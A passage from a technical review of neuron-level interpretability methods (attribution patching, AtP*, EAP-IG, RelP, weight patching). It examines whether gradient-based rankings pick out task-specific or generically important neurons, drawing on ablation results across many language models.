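Nanda uses two logical cases to show how interactions between neurons can make scores computed one neuron at a time misleading. In the OR case, the model gives the right answer if either neuron A or neuron B is active. Ablating only one doesn't change the answer, so neither looks important. But copying the activation of either neuron into the run on the counterfactual prompt is enough to produce the right answer, so both look important. In the AND case, the model gives the right answer only if both neurons are active. Ablating either one is enough to lose the right answer, but copying only one into the counterfactual run has no effect.

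Gradients have a similar problem. Suppose the metric is $m = xy$, where $x$ and $y$ are the activations of two neurons, and both are 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual. On the original prompt, each neuron has a gradient of 1 and an attribution patching score of 1, so the scores add up to 2, although removing both neurons lowers the metric by only 1. If the researcher takes the gradients on the counterfactual prompt instead, both gradients are 0 and the method misses both neurons.

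Two neurons in the same layer read the same input and neither can alter the other's activation, so their contributions to the layer's output add exactly. Liu and colleagues argue from this that the neurons' effects also add exactly, but their effects on the metric may not, because later blocks can respond nonlinearly to the combined output. The measurements show this in Llama-3.1-8B, where the joint effect of two top neurons differed from the sum of their separate effects by an average of 6.4% when the neurons were in the same layer and 25.9% when they were in different layers. In Qwen3-4B, both figures were below 3%. Individual scores therefore predict a group's effect more reliably in Qwen3-4B than in Llama-3.1-8B, at least for refusal.

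In Qwen3.5-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, the effects of single neurons were too small for the same test to give a usable result. A ranking can still find a group that works in such models, but checking the group's neurons one at a time would reveal little about the group as a whole.

### AtP\* and the errors of attribution patching

In 2024, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind published what they describe as the first systematic study comparing attribution patching with the activation patching it approximates. They used Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They were mainly concerned with false negatives, which are components with a large true effect but a small score. A researcher who patches the top-ranked components will discover any false positives among them, but will probably never test a neuron near the bottom. The team identified two common causes of false negatives and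 proposed a fix for each, calling the improved method AtP\*.

The first cause is saturated attention. An attention head compares a *query* vector at the current position with a *key* vector at each position it can see, and the softmax turns the results into weights that add up to 1. When only one key varies, its weight is an S-shaped function of its match with the query. Suppose the match is −6, which gives a weight of 0.0025. If the counterfactual key raises the match to 2, the weight rises to 0.88, but the slope at −6 predicts an increase of only 0.02. Attribution patching therefore greatly underestimates the key's effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives the rule that a small weight $\alpha$ becomes large only after the match rises by about $\log(1/\alpha)$, which is 6 here.

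The fix is to recompute the attention weights exactly with the patched query or key, and to use a gradient only for the computation that follows. Doing this for every query and key takes less computation than two forward passes. But it corrects only the scores of the queries and keys, so an MLP neuron that acts by changing a saturated attention weight in a later layer would still get too low a score.

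The second cause matters more for neurons. If a neuron's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, a small error in estimating one can make the estimated total far too small. Suppose the direct effect is 1.0 and the true indirect effect is −0.9, for a total of 0.1. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

Kramár and colleagues repair this with *GradDrop*, which repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's $L$ layers and blocks the gradient through a different layer each time:

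$$\text{GradDrop}_n = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left|\text{AtP}_n^{(\ell)}\right|$$

Here $\text{AtP}_n^{(\ell)}$ is the score with layer $\ell$ blocked. Suppose the neuron in the example belongs to a ten-layer model and its whole indirect effect passes through one later layer. Blocking that layer leaves the direct effect of 1.0. Blocking the neuron's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other eight gives 0.01 as before. The total is 1.08, and dividing by 9 gives 0.12. This is close to the true effect of 0.1 by chance. GradDrop is designed to keep the neuron high enough in the ranking for someone to test it, not to give an exact estimate.

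On a prompt where Pythia-12B has to name the country that contains Barcelona, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the three worst false negatives among the neurons. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the size of the total effect, as expected if direct and indirect effects were cancelling. The third had no direct effect. Two indirect paths might have cancelled in that case, but the ratio gives no evidence for it.

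Overall, attribution patching found the most important components with less computation than the alternatives, and AtP\* improved on it further, apart from needing extra backward passes upfront. The false negatives were a small minority. Cancellation tends to depend on the pair of prompts, so averaging over many pairs reduces the need for GradDrop. For neurons scored over a whole set of prompts, Kramár and colleagues recommend plain attribution patching.

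They also describe a check for what a ranking may have missed. The researcher patches random subsets of all the neurons, then compares the average effect of the subsets that contain a given neuron with the average effect of those that don't. The difference estimates the neuron's effect, and a statistical test then gives an upper limit on the effect of any neuron outside the top of the list. If neurons interact in pairs, the estimate's error is the sum of that neuron's interactions times the probability of including each neuron in a subset. They limited this error by keeping the probability at 1% or 3%.

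The AtP\* paper is less successful at explaining why the direction of patching matters. On indirect object identification, AtP\* did notably worse when activations were copied from the original prompt into the counterfactual run instead of the reverse. Neuron S illustrates one possible reason. On the counterfactual prompt, its activation is 0 and its slope is 0.725, which gives a score of 2.175, well above the true effect of 1.5, and moves S from behind T to first in the ranking. Nanda, who takes gradients at the counterfactual end, considers overestimates like this acceptable because a later test can correct them.

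Another option is to take the gradient halfway between the two prompts. *Whose Effect Is It?* finds that, when a test set contains every pair in both directions, ordinary attribution patching has roughly twice the error of the midpoint version, with the opposite sign. That result is for replacing a model's whole internal state at a position, and it holds only to leading order, so it may not apply to a strongly saturated neuron.

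*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes adding a second-order term to account for curvature. This should help when the metric curves gently, but the term is still computed from a single point. In the attention example, it would raise the predicted increase in the weight from 0.02 to about 0.10, when the true increase is 0.88. For neuron S it would change nothing, because the metric is straight around an activation of 3 and bends only at 2. A few exact measurements would reveal the error in both cases. The paper also describes Guided-AP, which uses such measurements to learn the systematic errors in attribution patching and correct the remaining scores.

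The approximation's accuracy also depends on the model and the size of the units. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared attribution patching with activation patching in models that control robots. In one of them, π0.5, the two methods' effects had a correlation of only 0.09, which was not statistically significant. For instructions with altered directions, attribution patching predicted a large positive effect, but activation patching measured a negative one. The comparison was of layers, and both Nanda and Kramár and colleagues expect a linear estimate to work better for small units such as neurons. Still, anyone who uses attribution patching on a new model can check it with little compute by running activation patching on a few dozen neurons from different parts of the ranking.

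## Whether top-ranked neurons damage one task or many

In the invented four-neuron example, attribution patching gave the generic neuron a score of zero. Testing whether gradient rankings avoid generic neurons in a real language model requires ablating the top neurons for one task and measuring the effect on other tasks. Li and Subramani did this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using six tasks and five models: Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with and without instruction tuning, and Qwen3-4B.

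Three of the tasks have short prompts: adding two-digit numbers, evaluating Boolean expressions such as "true and (false or true)", and indirect object identification. The two sets of ARC science questions and CopyColors are multiple-choice. CopyColors asks for the colour of an object in a short passage. Every prompt has a counterfactual partner. For addition, this is a different sum. For the multiple-choice tasks, it is the same question with the options reordered so that the correct letter changes.

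For each task, Li and Subramani scored every MLP neuron on 1,000 prompts and listed the top 10% for each prompt. A neuron entered the task's set if it appeared on at least half of the lists. They then zeroed the whole set and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts from each task. An answer counted as correct only if the correct token was the most probable in the entire vocabulary. Unlike a logit difference, this measure can detect generic importance.

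### The two scores

Li and Subramani used relevance patching (RelP) and a second gradient score, EAP-IG, which is short for edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. Michael Hanna and colleagues proposed EAP-IG in 2024 to score the connections, or edges, between units, but it also works for the units themselves. It moves the model's token vectors in a straight line from the counterfactual prompt $z'$ to the original prompt $z$, takes the gradient at five points on the way, and multiplies the average by the change in the neuron's activation:

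$$\text{EAP-IG}_n = (a_n - a'_n)\cdot\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=0}^{4}\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_n}\bigg|_{\,z' + \frac{k}{5}(z - z')}$$

Li and Subramani subtract the activations in the opposite order, which reverses the sign. Averaging should help with a saturated neuron like S. Li and Subramani ran RelP's altered backward pass on the counterfactual prompt.

The metric was the log probability of the right answer, not the difference in log probability between two answers, so a neuron that raises the probability of every plausible answer also gets credit. If such a neuron is steadily active, only the factor $a_n - a'_n$ keeps it out of the ranking.

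### Damage to other tasks

The table shows the specificity gap in accuracy points, averaged over the six tasks. The gap is the damage from a task's own units minus the average damage from other tasks' units.

| Model | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP | Heads and blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and blocks, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 26.0 | 17.9 | 0.4 | 13.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 31.4 | 34.0 | 1.1 | 13.7 |
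| Llama 3.2 3B | 19.9 | 17.5 | −0.6 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 26.4 | 27.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 43.5 | 36.7 | 2.7 | −1.0 |
| Mean | 29.4 | 26.8 | 0.7 | 5.4 |

The gap is large for neurons in every model with both scores. It is close to zero for attention heads and whole MLP blocks, except in the Gemma models with RelP.

The averages combine very different results across tasks. In Gemma 2 2B with EAP-IG, ablating a task's own neurons removed all of the model's accuracy on addition and more than half of it on the three multiple-choice tasks. Indirect object identification and Boolean logic showed no gap. The Boolean logic result is easy to explain, because the model was close to guessing on a true-or-false question before any ablation.

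Indirect object identification is the real exception, since the model's accuracy started at 100% and stayed there. Li and Subramani found a clue to why when they repeated the experiment with features instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained on the model's activations, rewrites each activation vector as a sum of learned directions called features, only a few of which are active at once. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across prompts left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each prompt's own top 10% of features lowered the log probability of the right name by 12 to 20, which divides its probability by at least 160,000.

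They conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. The second claim seems right, but the first needs qualifying. Both prompts in a pair share a template, so a feature that detected only the template would score zero. The recurring features must also respond to something that changes between the prompts, perhaps the position of the repeated name.

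Ablating other tasks' neurons can do damage even when the gap is positive. In Gemma 2 2B, the multiple-choice tasks lost 26–31% of their accuracy on average when another task's neurons were ablated. CopyColors' own set had about 6,900 neurons, and the published figures imply that ablating the same number of random neurons reduced its accuracy by at most about 11%. The other tasks' sets averaged only about 1,200 neurons but did more than twice as much damage to CopyColors, so they probably include some neurons that several tasks depend on.

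The difference in set size also affects the gap. CopyColors had by far the largest set in Gemma 2 2B, so part of its gap may come from ablating more neurons. The ARC Challenge set, by contrast, had only about 170 neurons, but ablating it damaged ARC Challenge more than ablating other tasks' sets, which averaged about 2,600 neurons. This result is stronger evidence of specificity than the average gap.

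Li and Subramani repeated the test with mean ablation, replacing each neuron's activation with its average on counterfactual prompts from the task under test. The neuron-level gaps rose to 36.1 points for EAP-IG and 30.7 for RelP, although the damage from ablating a task's own neurons rather than random ones did not increase. Mean ablation mostly preserves steady activity, so some of the damage to other tasks under zero ablation probably came from removing steady activity that all the tasks used.

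Longer lists of neurons are less task-specific. When Li and Subramani took the top 30% of neurons for each prompt instead of the top 10%, the gaps fell to 18.1 and 14.8 points.

The requirement that a neuron recur on half the prompts would tend to select generic neurons if the scores ranked them highly, so the gaps are large in spite of it. But under EAP-IG, a median of only 3.9% of a prompt's top neurons belonged to the task's set, compared with 88.6% for heads and blocks. The ablations therefore leave out nearly all of the neurons that the method ranks highly on a typical prompt. Those neurons might be specific to the task, specific to the prompt, or noise in the scores.

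### How the size of the unit changes the result

The same score, applied to the same model, identifies task-specific neurons but generic blocks. These results are compatible because a block can contain neurons specific to different tasks. Suppose a block contains two neurons. Ablating the first lowers the metric for task 1 by 2 and has no effect on task 2, and ablating the second does the reverse. Each neuron has a specificity score of 2 for its own task. Ablating the whole block lowers both metrics by 2, so the block has a specificity score of 0 for either task, even though it contains no generic neuron.

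Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks of 9,216 neurons each and 208 attention heads, for a total of 234 units. The top 10% is about 24 units, and under EAP-IG nearly all of them were MLP blocks, so the lists for different tasks were almost bound to be similar. Ablating the units on any one list switches off most of the model's neurons, which damages every task.

Llama and Qwen have more heads, and their lists were less uniform, but the gap was still close to zero. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six tasks shared 17 units: 14 of the 28 MLP blocks and three attention heads. Li and Subramani also ablated only the heads and blocks that were in one task's set but not another's. This usually damaged the remaining tasks at least as much as the task the units came from. The exception was addition, where the ablation removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

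The choice of score can affect which units rank highest more than the choice of task does. Li and Subramani measured the similarity of two sets with the *Jaccard index*, the number of units in both sets divided by the number in at least one. For heads and blocks, the sets that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an average index of 0.23, while the sets that EAP-IG found for two different tasks averaged 0.56.

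For neurons, this order reverses. The sets selected by EAP-IG and RelP for the same task overlapped by 0.16, while sets for different tasks hardly overlapped, except those for the two ARC tasks. The two scores thus selected mostly different neurons but produced similar specificity gaps. This fits Yavuz's finding that separate groups of neurons can each change the same answer.

Specificity does not keep increasing as the units get smaller. In Gemma 2 2B, the gap was 28.3% of the original accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. The feature sets were about a tenth the size of the neuron sets, which makes them easier to inspect, but ablating them did not isolate a task any better.

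### The claim about gradient methods

Liu and colleagues claimed that gradient methods find neurons that are important whatever the task. EAP-IG and RelP are both gradient methods, and in five models their top neurons damaged the task they were ranked for much more than other tasks. The claim therefore does not hold for gradient methods in general.

It could still be right about the gradient methods that Liu and colleagues tested. EAP-IG and RelP, as Li and Subramani used them, are contrastive, while the plain gradient and gradient times activation are not. Large gaps for the two contrastive scores don't establish what gaps the other two would produce. The experiment also did not include perturbation probing, so it gives no evidence on whether the neurons selected by that method are more specific.

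### Forty-six tasks in larger models

Li and Subramani used models with at most four billion parameters. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) applied ordinary attribution patching to six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and OLMo families. To test whether language models have specialized parts, as the human brain does, they chose 46 tasks in four domains that rely on different brain networks: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning.

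Each task consists of pairs of prompts with different right answers, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". Han and colleagues kept only pairs for which the model got both answers right. They scored neurons at the last token before the answer and selected the top 0.1% of those with positive scores, about 1,300 to 2,500 neurons per task. Then they ablated one task's neurons while the model did a second task, replacing each activation with its value on the second task's counterfactual prompt.

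On average, this lowered accuracy by 25.9 points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains. The table gives the results for each domain.

| Domain | Tasks | Its neurons ablated: drop on its other tasks | Its neurons ablated: drop on other domains | Other domains' neurons ablated: drop on its tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
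| Language | 8 | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The specificity gap is based only on the comparison in the last column, so it can miss a set of neurons that damages every task. The comparison in the second-to-last column would reveal such a set. Both comparisons showed differences in the same direction in every domain, though neither difference was statistically significant for social reasoning.

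Counterfactual values could have hidden the importance of neurons that are equally active on both prompts, so Han and colleagues' zero-ablation results on Qwen2.5-32B are a useful check. Ablating language neurons lowered accuracy by 8.5 points on other language tasks and by 0.7 on other domains. Ablating formal reasoning neurons lowered it by 6.2 points on other formal reasoning tasks and by 0.7 on other domains. These effects are much smaller than with counterfactual values, but they show little sign of damage across domains. This is direct evidence that a gradient ranking can largely avoid generic neurons.

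As in the smaller models, the length of the list made a large difference. The figures below are for counterfactual ablation in Qwen2.5-32B.

| Share of neurons ablated | Drop within the domain | Drop on other domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 15.0 | 1.2 | 12.9 |
| 0.1% | 18.3 | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 29.0 | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| 5% | 43.0 | 16.6 | 2.6 |

Ablating more of the top-ranked neurons does more damage to related tasks, but damage to unrelated tasks grows faster. Two studies that ablate different numbers of neurons could easily reach different conclusions about the same method. The number of neurons ablated may also be one reason other tasks' neurons did so much more damage in Gemma 2 2B, where the average set contained nearly 1% of the model's neurons.

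Han and colleagues did not measure the damage to the task that supplied the neurons, so their results show specificity to a domain, not to a single task. They interpret the domains as types of reasoning, but similar prompts and answers could produce part of the pattern. Nine of the 20 formal tasks are arithmetic, and seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template with two worked examples. A neuron that promotes digits just before the answer would help with nearly all of the arithmetic tasks without doing any arithmetic.

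They also tested whether shared vocabulary could explain the domains, using GPT-2, an older model that can represent the tasks' vocabulary but can't do the reasoning tasks. In GPT-2, the overlap between neuron sets separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. Shared vocabulary alone therefore doesn't seem to account for the domains. But GPT-2 is a much weaker model overall, so this result can't rule out every effect of wording or format.

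### Weight Patching

A contrast can also be between two models instead of two prompts. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a base model with a version later trained to follow instructions. They copied one neuron's input and output weights from the trained model into the base model, then ran the same prompt to see how much of the trained model's behaviour those weights would reproduce.

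To measure this, they first found a direction in the residual stream that represents the instruction. They ran the trained model on prompts with and without the instruction and averaged the difference between the two residual-stream vectors. Let $F$ be the similarity between a model's residual-stream vector and this direction. The score for neuron $n$ on a prompt is

$$E_n = \frac{F(\text{base with } n\text{'s trained weights}) - F(\text{base})}{F(\text{trained}) - F(\text{base})}$$

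If $F$ is 0.20 in the base model, 0.60 in the trained model and 0.21 after copying one neuron, then that neuron restores 2.5% of the difference.

Sun and colleagues studied six instructions, including writing in capital letters, avoiding commas and adding a title. They restored the top 2,000 neurons for one instruction together and tested the model on all six. Recovery was usually strongest on the instruction used to select the neurons and weaker on the others. Because all six instructions concern the form of the output, this is a harder test of task specificity than comparing addition with science questions. But it only measures what restoring the neurons recovers, not what the model loses without them.

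The two sets of weights are the same for all six instructions, so any differences between the instructions' top-ranked neurons must come from the prompts and the direction used in $F$. A neuron that later training changed to support instructions in general could rank highly for all six.

Testing every neuron in this way takes so long that Sun and colleagues mostly rank neurons with a gradient approximation. They multiply the change in each weight by the gradient of $F$ with respect to that weight and add up the products:

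$$F(\text{base with } n\text{'s trained weights}) - F(\text{base}) \approx \sum_{p} \Delta\theta_p\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta_p}$$

The sum is over the neuron's weights, and $\Delta\theta_p$ is the change in weight $p$ from later training. This is attribution patching with weights in place of activations. Sun and colleagues also ran the full set of exact tests, so their results allow a rare direct comparison of gradient and intervention rankings for every neuron in a language model.

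| Model | Share of top 1,000 neurons in common | Time for exact tests | Time for gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 80% | 25 hours | 6 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | 5.6 days | 5 seconds |
| Llama 2 13B | 49% | 20 days | 28 seconds |

The two rankings use the same prompts, metric and pair of models, so any disagreement comes from the straight-line approximation. In the two larger models, the approximation replaced about half of the top 1,000 neurons. The top 20 attention heads overlapped by 66–68% in all three models, so agreement on heads did not fall as it did for neurons.

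We can't tell from low overlap which ranking has more generic neurons, because the error from a linear approximation can move both generic and task-specific neurons up or down a ranking. But the table shows that using gradients can change a ranking substantially even when the contrast is the same.

### How the comparison tasks change the result

Grammar shows clearly why the other tasks matter. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) looked for units that respond to 67 kinds of grammatical error in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. Their units are coordinates of the residual stream, not MLP neurons. For each kind of error, they took 1,000 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and selected the 1% of units whose activation sizes differed most reliably between the two. They used no gradients or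 interventions in this selection.

Different kinds of agreement shared many units. The sets for two tests of subject-verb agreement ("the keys are") overlapped by 40% on average, and those for two tests of determiner-noun agreement ("these keys") by 69%. Overlap across these two categories and a third, agreement between a pronoun such as "herself" and its noun, was 15–23%. The agreement sets overlapped with those for other kinds of grammar by only 6–8%. A unit for subject-verb agreement could therefore look fairly general when compared with other agreement tests but quite specific when compared with the rest of grammar.

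Some of the shared units may respond to unexpected words in general rather than to agreement. Kryvosheieva and colleagues made a control set by replacing a noun or verb with another of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but left the grammar intact. The units that responded to these changes overlapped with the agreement units by 13%, not far below the lowest overlap across agreement categories, 15%.

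The study also doesn't show that the shared units help the model get several kinds of agreement right. Kryvosheieva and colleagues ablated each set of units and tested the model only on new sentences with the same kind of agreement. Zeroing the selected units lowered accuracy by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. Replacing the activations with an average instead lowered it by 7.9 and 5.8 points, a much smaller gap. To learn whether a shared unit matters for both kinds of agreement, one would have to ablate the units selected for one kind and test the model on the other.

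Han and colleagues ran that sort of test, and their results show how much a specificity score can depend on the tasks used for comparison. Ablating the neurons for one language task lowered performance by 20.4 points on the other language tasks and by 0.46 points on tasks from other domains. The table assumes a drop of 30 points on the task itself, a figure they did not measure, and shows the specificity score for the same neurons against each set of comparison tasks.

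| Comparison tasks | Mean drop on them | Specificity score |
|---|---|---|
| The 7 other language tasks | 20.4 | 9.6 |
| All 45 other tasks | 3.6 | 26.4 |
| The 38 tasks in other domains | 0.5 | 29.5 |

The neurons and their effects are the same in every row. The last row is relevant to someone who wants to change how a model handles verb agreement without affecting its arithmetic. If the goal is instead to leave the rest of the model's grammar alone, the first row is relevant because it shows that these neurons do much more than handle verb agreement.

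## Removing generally important neurons from a ranking

Contrastive gradient scores mostly avoid generic neurons, but many studies use gradient times activation or integrated gradients with a zero reference. Some of these studies then remove generic neurons from the ranking. Ablating the ranked neurons before and after this removal directly tests the scores behind Liu and colleagues' claim that gradient methods find generic neurons.

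### Neurons that recur

In 2022, Damai Dai and colleagues introduced *knowledge neurons*, the neurons in BERT that express a single fact, such as Paris being the capital of France. They scored each neuron with integrated gradients on several paraphrases of the fact and kept the neurons that scored high on most of them. This filter removes neurons that respond only to the wording of one paraphrase. But it keeps neurons that the model needs for every sentence, because they score high on every paraphrase.

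QRNCA (query-relevant neuron cluster attribution) penalises recurrence across different questions instead. Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, apply it to multiple-choice questions in Llama 2 7B. For each question, they list the neurons whose integrated-gradients score is more than a fifth of the highest score. If there are $N$ questions and a neuron appears on $f_n$ of the lists, they multiply its score by

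$$\log\frac{N}{f_n+1}$$

With 100 questions, this formula multiplies the score of a neuron that appears on four lists by 3.0, one on 49 lists by 0.69, and one on 99 lists by zero. Search engines use a similar formula to give less weight to words like "the". Chen and colleagues then take the top 20 neurons for each question and delete any that appear on more than 30% of the lists, which leaves 13 to 15 on average.

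To test the result, they zero a question's neurons and measure how much the probability of the right answer changes. They divide the average change by the average change on questions from unrelated fields, so a ratio of 1 means no specificity.

| Ranking | Ratio for school subjects | Ratio for facts in six languages |
|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.55 | 1.0 |
| 2022 score, adapted to multiple choice | 1.0 | 1.8 |
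| QRNCA's gradient score alone | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| With down-weighting | 1.8 | 8.5 |
| With down-weighting and deletion | 5.6 | 36.0 |

For school subjects, the top neurons in the unfiltered gradient rankings affected answers to unrelated questions about as much as answers to related ones. Removing the common neurons from the rankings helped most. Many of these were in the last layers, where they promoted option letters such as "B", punctuation and words like "and".

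Changing the neurons from the full method flipped 18.2% of the answers to their own questions on school subjects, compared with 3.8% for the adapted 2022 score, so the higher ratio doesn't come only from a smaller effect on unrelated questions. However, Chen and colleagues tested each set of neurons on the question used to find it, and their unrelated questions were also multiple-choice. The ratios therefore don't show whether changing the neurons leaves performance on general benchmarks intact.

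### Subtracting a control task

Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons that help models answer questions about everyday life in 16 countries. They scored neurons, including coordinates inside the attention blocks, by gradient times activation. They then subtracted each neuron's score on a control dataset that kept the answer options and formatting instructions but left out the question. They took the top 1% of MLP neurons and the top 0.2% of attention neurons. Finally, they removed any neuron in the top 1% for a reading task whose answer was always a country named in the passage, because such a neuron might respond only to country names.

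The subtraction cancels a generic neuron's score only if the score is the same with and without the question. It is probably lower without the question, because Yamamoto and colleagues weight each score by the probability of the right answer, and the model can only guess when the question is missing. Suppose a neuron's unweighted score is 0.1 on both versions, and the right answer has a probability of 0.6 with the question and 0.25 without. The weighted scores are 0.06 and 0.025, so 0.035 remains after the subtraction.

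The neurons were found using questions about food, work and sport, then tested on questions about education, family and holidays. This is a harder test than using new questions on the same topics. The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost when the neurons were masked, so a negative number is an improvement.

| Model | Culture, new topics | CommonsenseQA | QNLI (does a passage answer a question?) | MRPC (are two sentences paraphrases?) |
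|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.3 | 4.6 | 2.6 | −0.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.4 | 1.6 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.1 | 6.5 | −4.9 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 28.0 | 24.8 | 15.8 | 4.6 |
| phi-4 | 28.8 | 9.8 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| Falcon3 10B | 22.5 | 7.9 | 4.3 | 0.2 |

Yamamoto and colleagues conclude that general performance remains largely unaffected. That is fair for the Gemma models but not for Llama, which lost almost as much on CommonsenseQA as on culture. Masking random neurons lowered Llama's CommonsenseQA score by only 3.9 points. On QNLI, Llama fell to the level of guessing, although masking random neurons produced more than half as large a drop. Yamamoto and colleagues point out that some CommonsenseQA questions concern particular countries, but this doesn't explain why Llama lost five times as much as Gemma 3 12B on the same questions.

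### Deleting neurons that every task shares

Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of gradient times activation, reported in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*. They used seven tasks: three legal benchmarks, school mathematics (GSM8K), medicine, physical common sense (PIQA) and translation. For each task, they listed the top 0.5% of neurons, zeroed them and measured accuracy on all seven tasks. Then they removed the neurons that appeared on all seven lists from each list and repeated the test with the rest.

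| Model | Share of each list common to all seven | What zeroing a full list damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 14% | Mostly its own task |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 7% | Mostly its own task |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0% | Mostly its own task |
| Olmo 3 7B | 20% | Nearly every task, for five of the seven lists |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 37% | Nearly every task, except for the mathematics list |
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | Nearly every task |
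| Qwen3-14B | 6% | Nearly every task |

Onami and colleagues report that, after they deleted generally important neurons from each list, zeroing the remaining neurons mainly damaged the list's own task in all seven models. The unfiltered gradient rankings therefore seem to have contained generic neurons in four of the models, as Liu and colleagues would predict. In Gemma 3 12B, zeroing the neurons in these rankings did much less harm to other tasks.

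The amount of overlap between lists doesn't reliably predict how much damage the shared neurons do. Gemma 3 12B's lists shared 14% of their neurons, yet zeroing one list mostly didn't affect the other tasks. Qwen3-8B's lists shared only 316 of 5,529 neurons (about 6%), but zeroing one list broke almost every task. A few of those 316 could be responsible, since removing a single super weight can ruin Llama-7B.

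Some of these accuracy figures are hard to interpret. PIQA has two options, so guessing scores 50%, but zeroing the neurons on its list took Qwen3-8B from 78.8% to 0%. The model must have stopped giving valid answers, which is different from losing its knowledge of physics. GPT-OSS-20B scored only 11.2% on PIQA before any ablation, and zeroing random neurons raised that to 38.9%. Gemma 4 E4B started at 0.8%. Accuracy that starts near zero has little room to fall, so Gemma 3 12B, which started at 82.4%, gives the most convincing result of the three models whose full lists looked specific.

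### Choosing which tokens count

Chat prompts contain special tokens that separate instructions, worked examples and answers. Song, He and colleagues (2024), in *Does Large Language Model Contain Task-Specific Neurons?*, found that adding noise at these tokens in Llama 2 7B disturbed the answer more than adding noise at ordinary words. Their method, causal gradient variation with special tokens (CGVST), therefore measures gradients only for the prediction of the special tokens. They hoped this would leave out neurons that process ordinary English. They selected 5% of the neurons for each of eight tasks and suppressed them.

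| Neurons suppressed | Accuracy on their own task | Accuracy on the other seven |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8% | 56.8% |
| Random | 55.3% | 54.2% |
| Gradients at all tokens | 36.1% | 39.8% |
| Gradients at the markers | 13.8% | 26.8% |

Using only the markers increased the gap between damage to the target task and damage to other tasks from about 4 points to 13. But the other tasks still lost 30 points, more than half of their accuracy. For three of the eight tasks, suppressing the task's neurons hurt some other task more than the task itself. For example, suppressing the neurons for judging cause and effect left 66% of the original accuracy on that task but only 20% on sorting news by topic. All eight tasks use the same markers, so the method may partly select neurons that handle the layout of a prompt.

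Song and colleagues also checked how well the model predicted ordinary instruction text. Perplexity was 3.48 before suppression and stayed between 3.34 and 3.68 whichever task's neurons they suppressed, so they would have missed most of the damage to other tasks if they had checked only text prediction.

### Comparing right and wrong answers

A score can also contrast answers instead of prompts. In NeuronLLM, the method of Li, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, the metric is the probability of the right letter when the model has only the four options to choose from:

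$$P = \frac{e^{z_{\text{right}}}}{e^{z_A}+e^{z_B}+e^{z_C}+e^{z_D}}$$

Like a logit difference, $P$ gives no credit to a neuron that raises every option equally. A neuron necessary for understanding the question can still score high, because removing it makes the right option harder to tell from the wrong ones.

Li and colleagues also shuffle each question's options in three ways and add up the scores, to avoid crediting neurons for lucky guesses. They discard any neuron that ranks among the strongest in favor of the right answer on one example and among the strongest against it on another.

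The four tasks tested were recognising names, finding phrases, judging sentiment and commonsense reasoning. With a budget of 100 neurons, zeroing the supportive ones lowered accuracy by an average of 42% of its original value in Llama 2 7B, 46% in Baichuan 2 7B and 23% in Llama 2 13B. Zeroing random neurons had almost no effect.

The four lists still shared some neurons, and changing these affected all four tasks in similar ways, so contrasting the answers had not removed every widely important neuron. Once Li and colleagues excluded the shared neurons, each list's remaining neurons mainly affected that list's task. However, all four tasks use the same four-option format, so this result is weak evidence that ablating those neurons would leave translation or ordinary writing unaffected.

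### Always-on neurons

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, excluded generic neurons without choosing any tasks. They ran ten million prompts through Llama 3.1 8B and scored each neuron by the magnitude of its activation times the gradient of the log probability of the model's most likely next token. For each prompt, they kept the top five neurons in each of the first 30 layers.

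A neuron is *always on* if it makes the top five in its layer for more than 20% of prompts. Only 17 neurons qualified. Each layer has 14,336 neurons, so a neuron picked at random would make the top five for 0.035% of prompts.

Shilov and colleagues then looked for *communities*, groups of neurons that rank highly together more often than their separate frequencies would predict. They judged each community by three ablations:

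- zeroing the community, which should change the prediction
- zeroing all the other MLP neurons in the same layers, which should leave the prediction nearly unchanged
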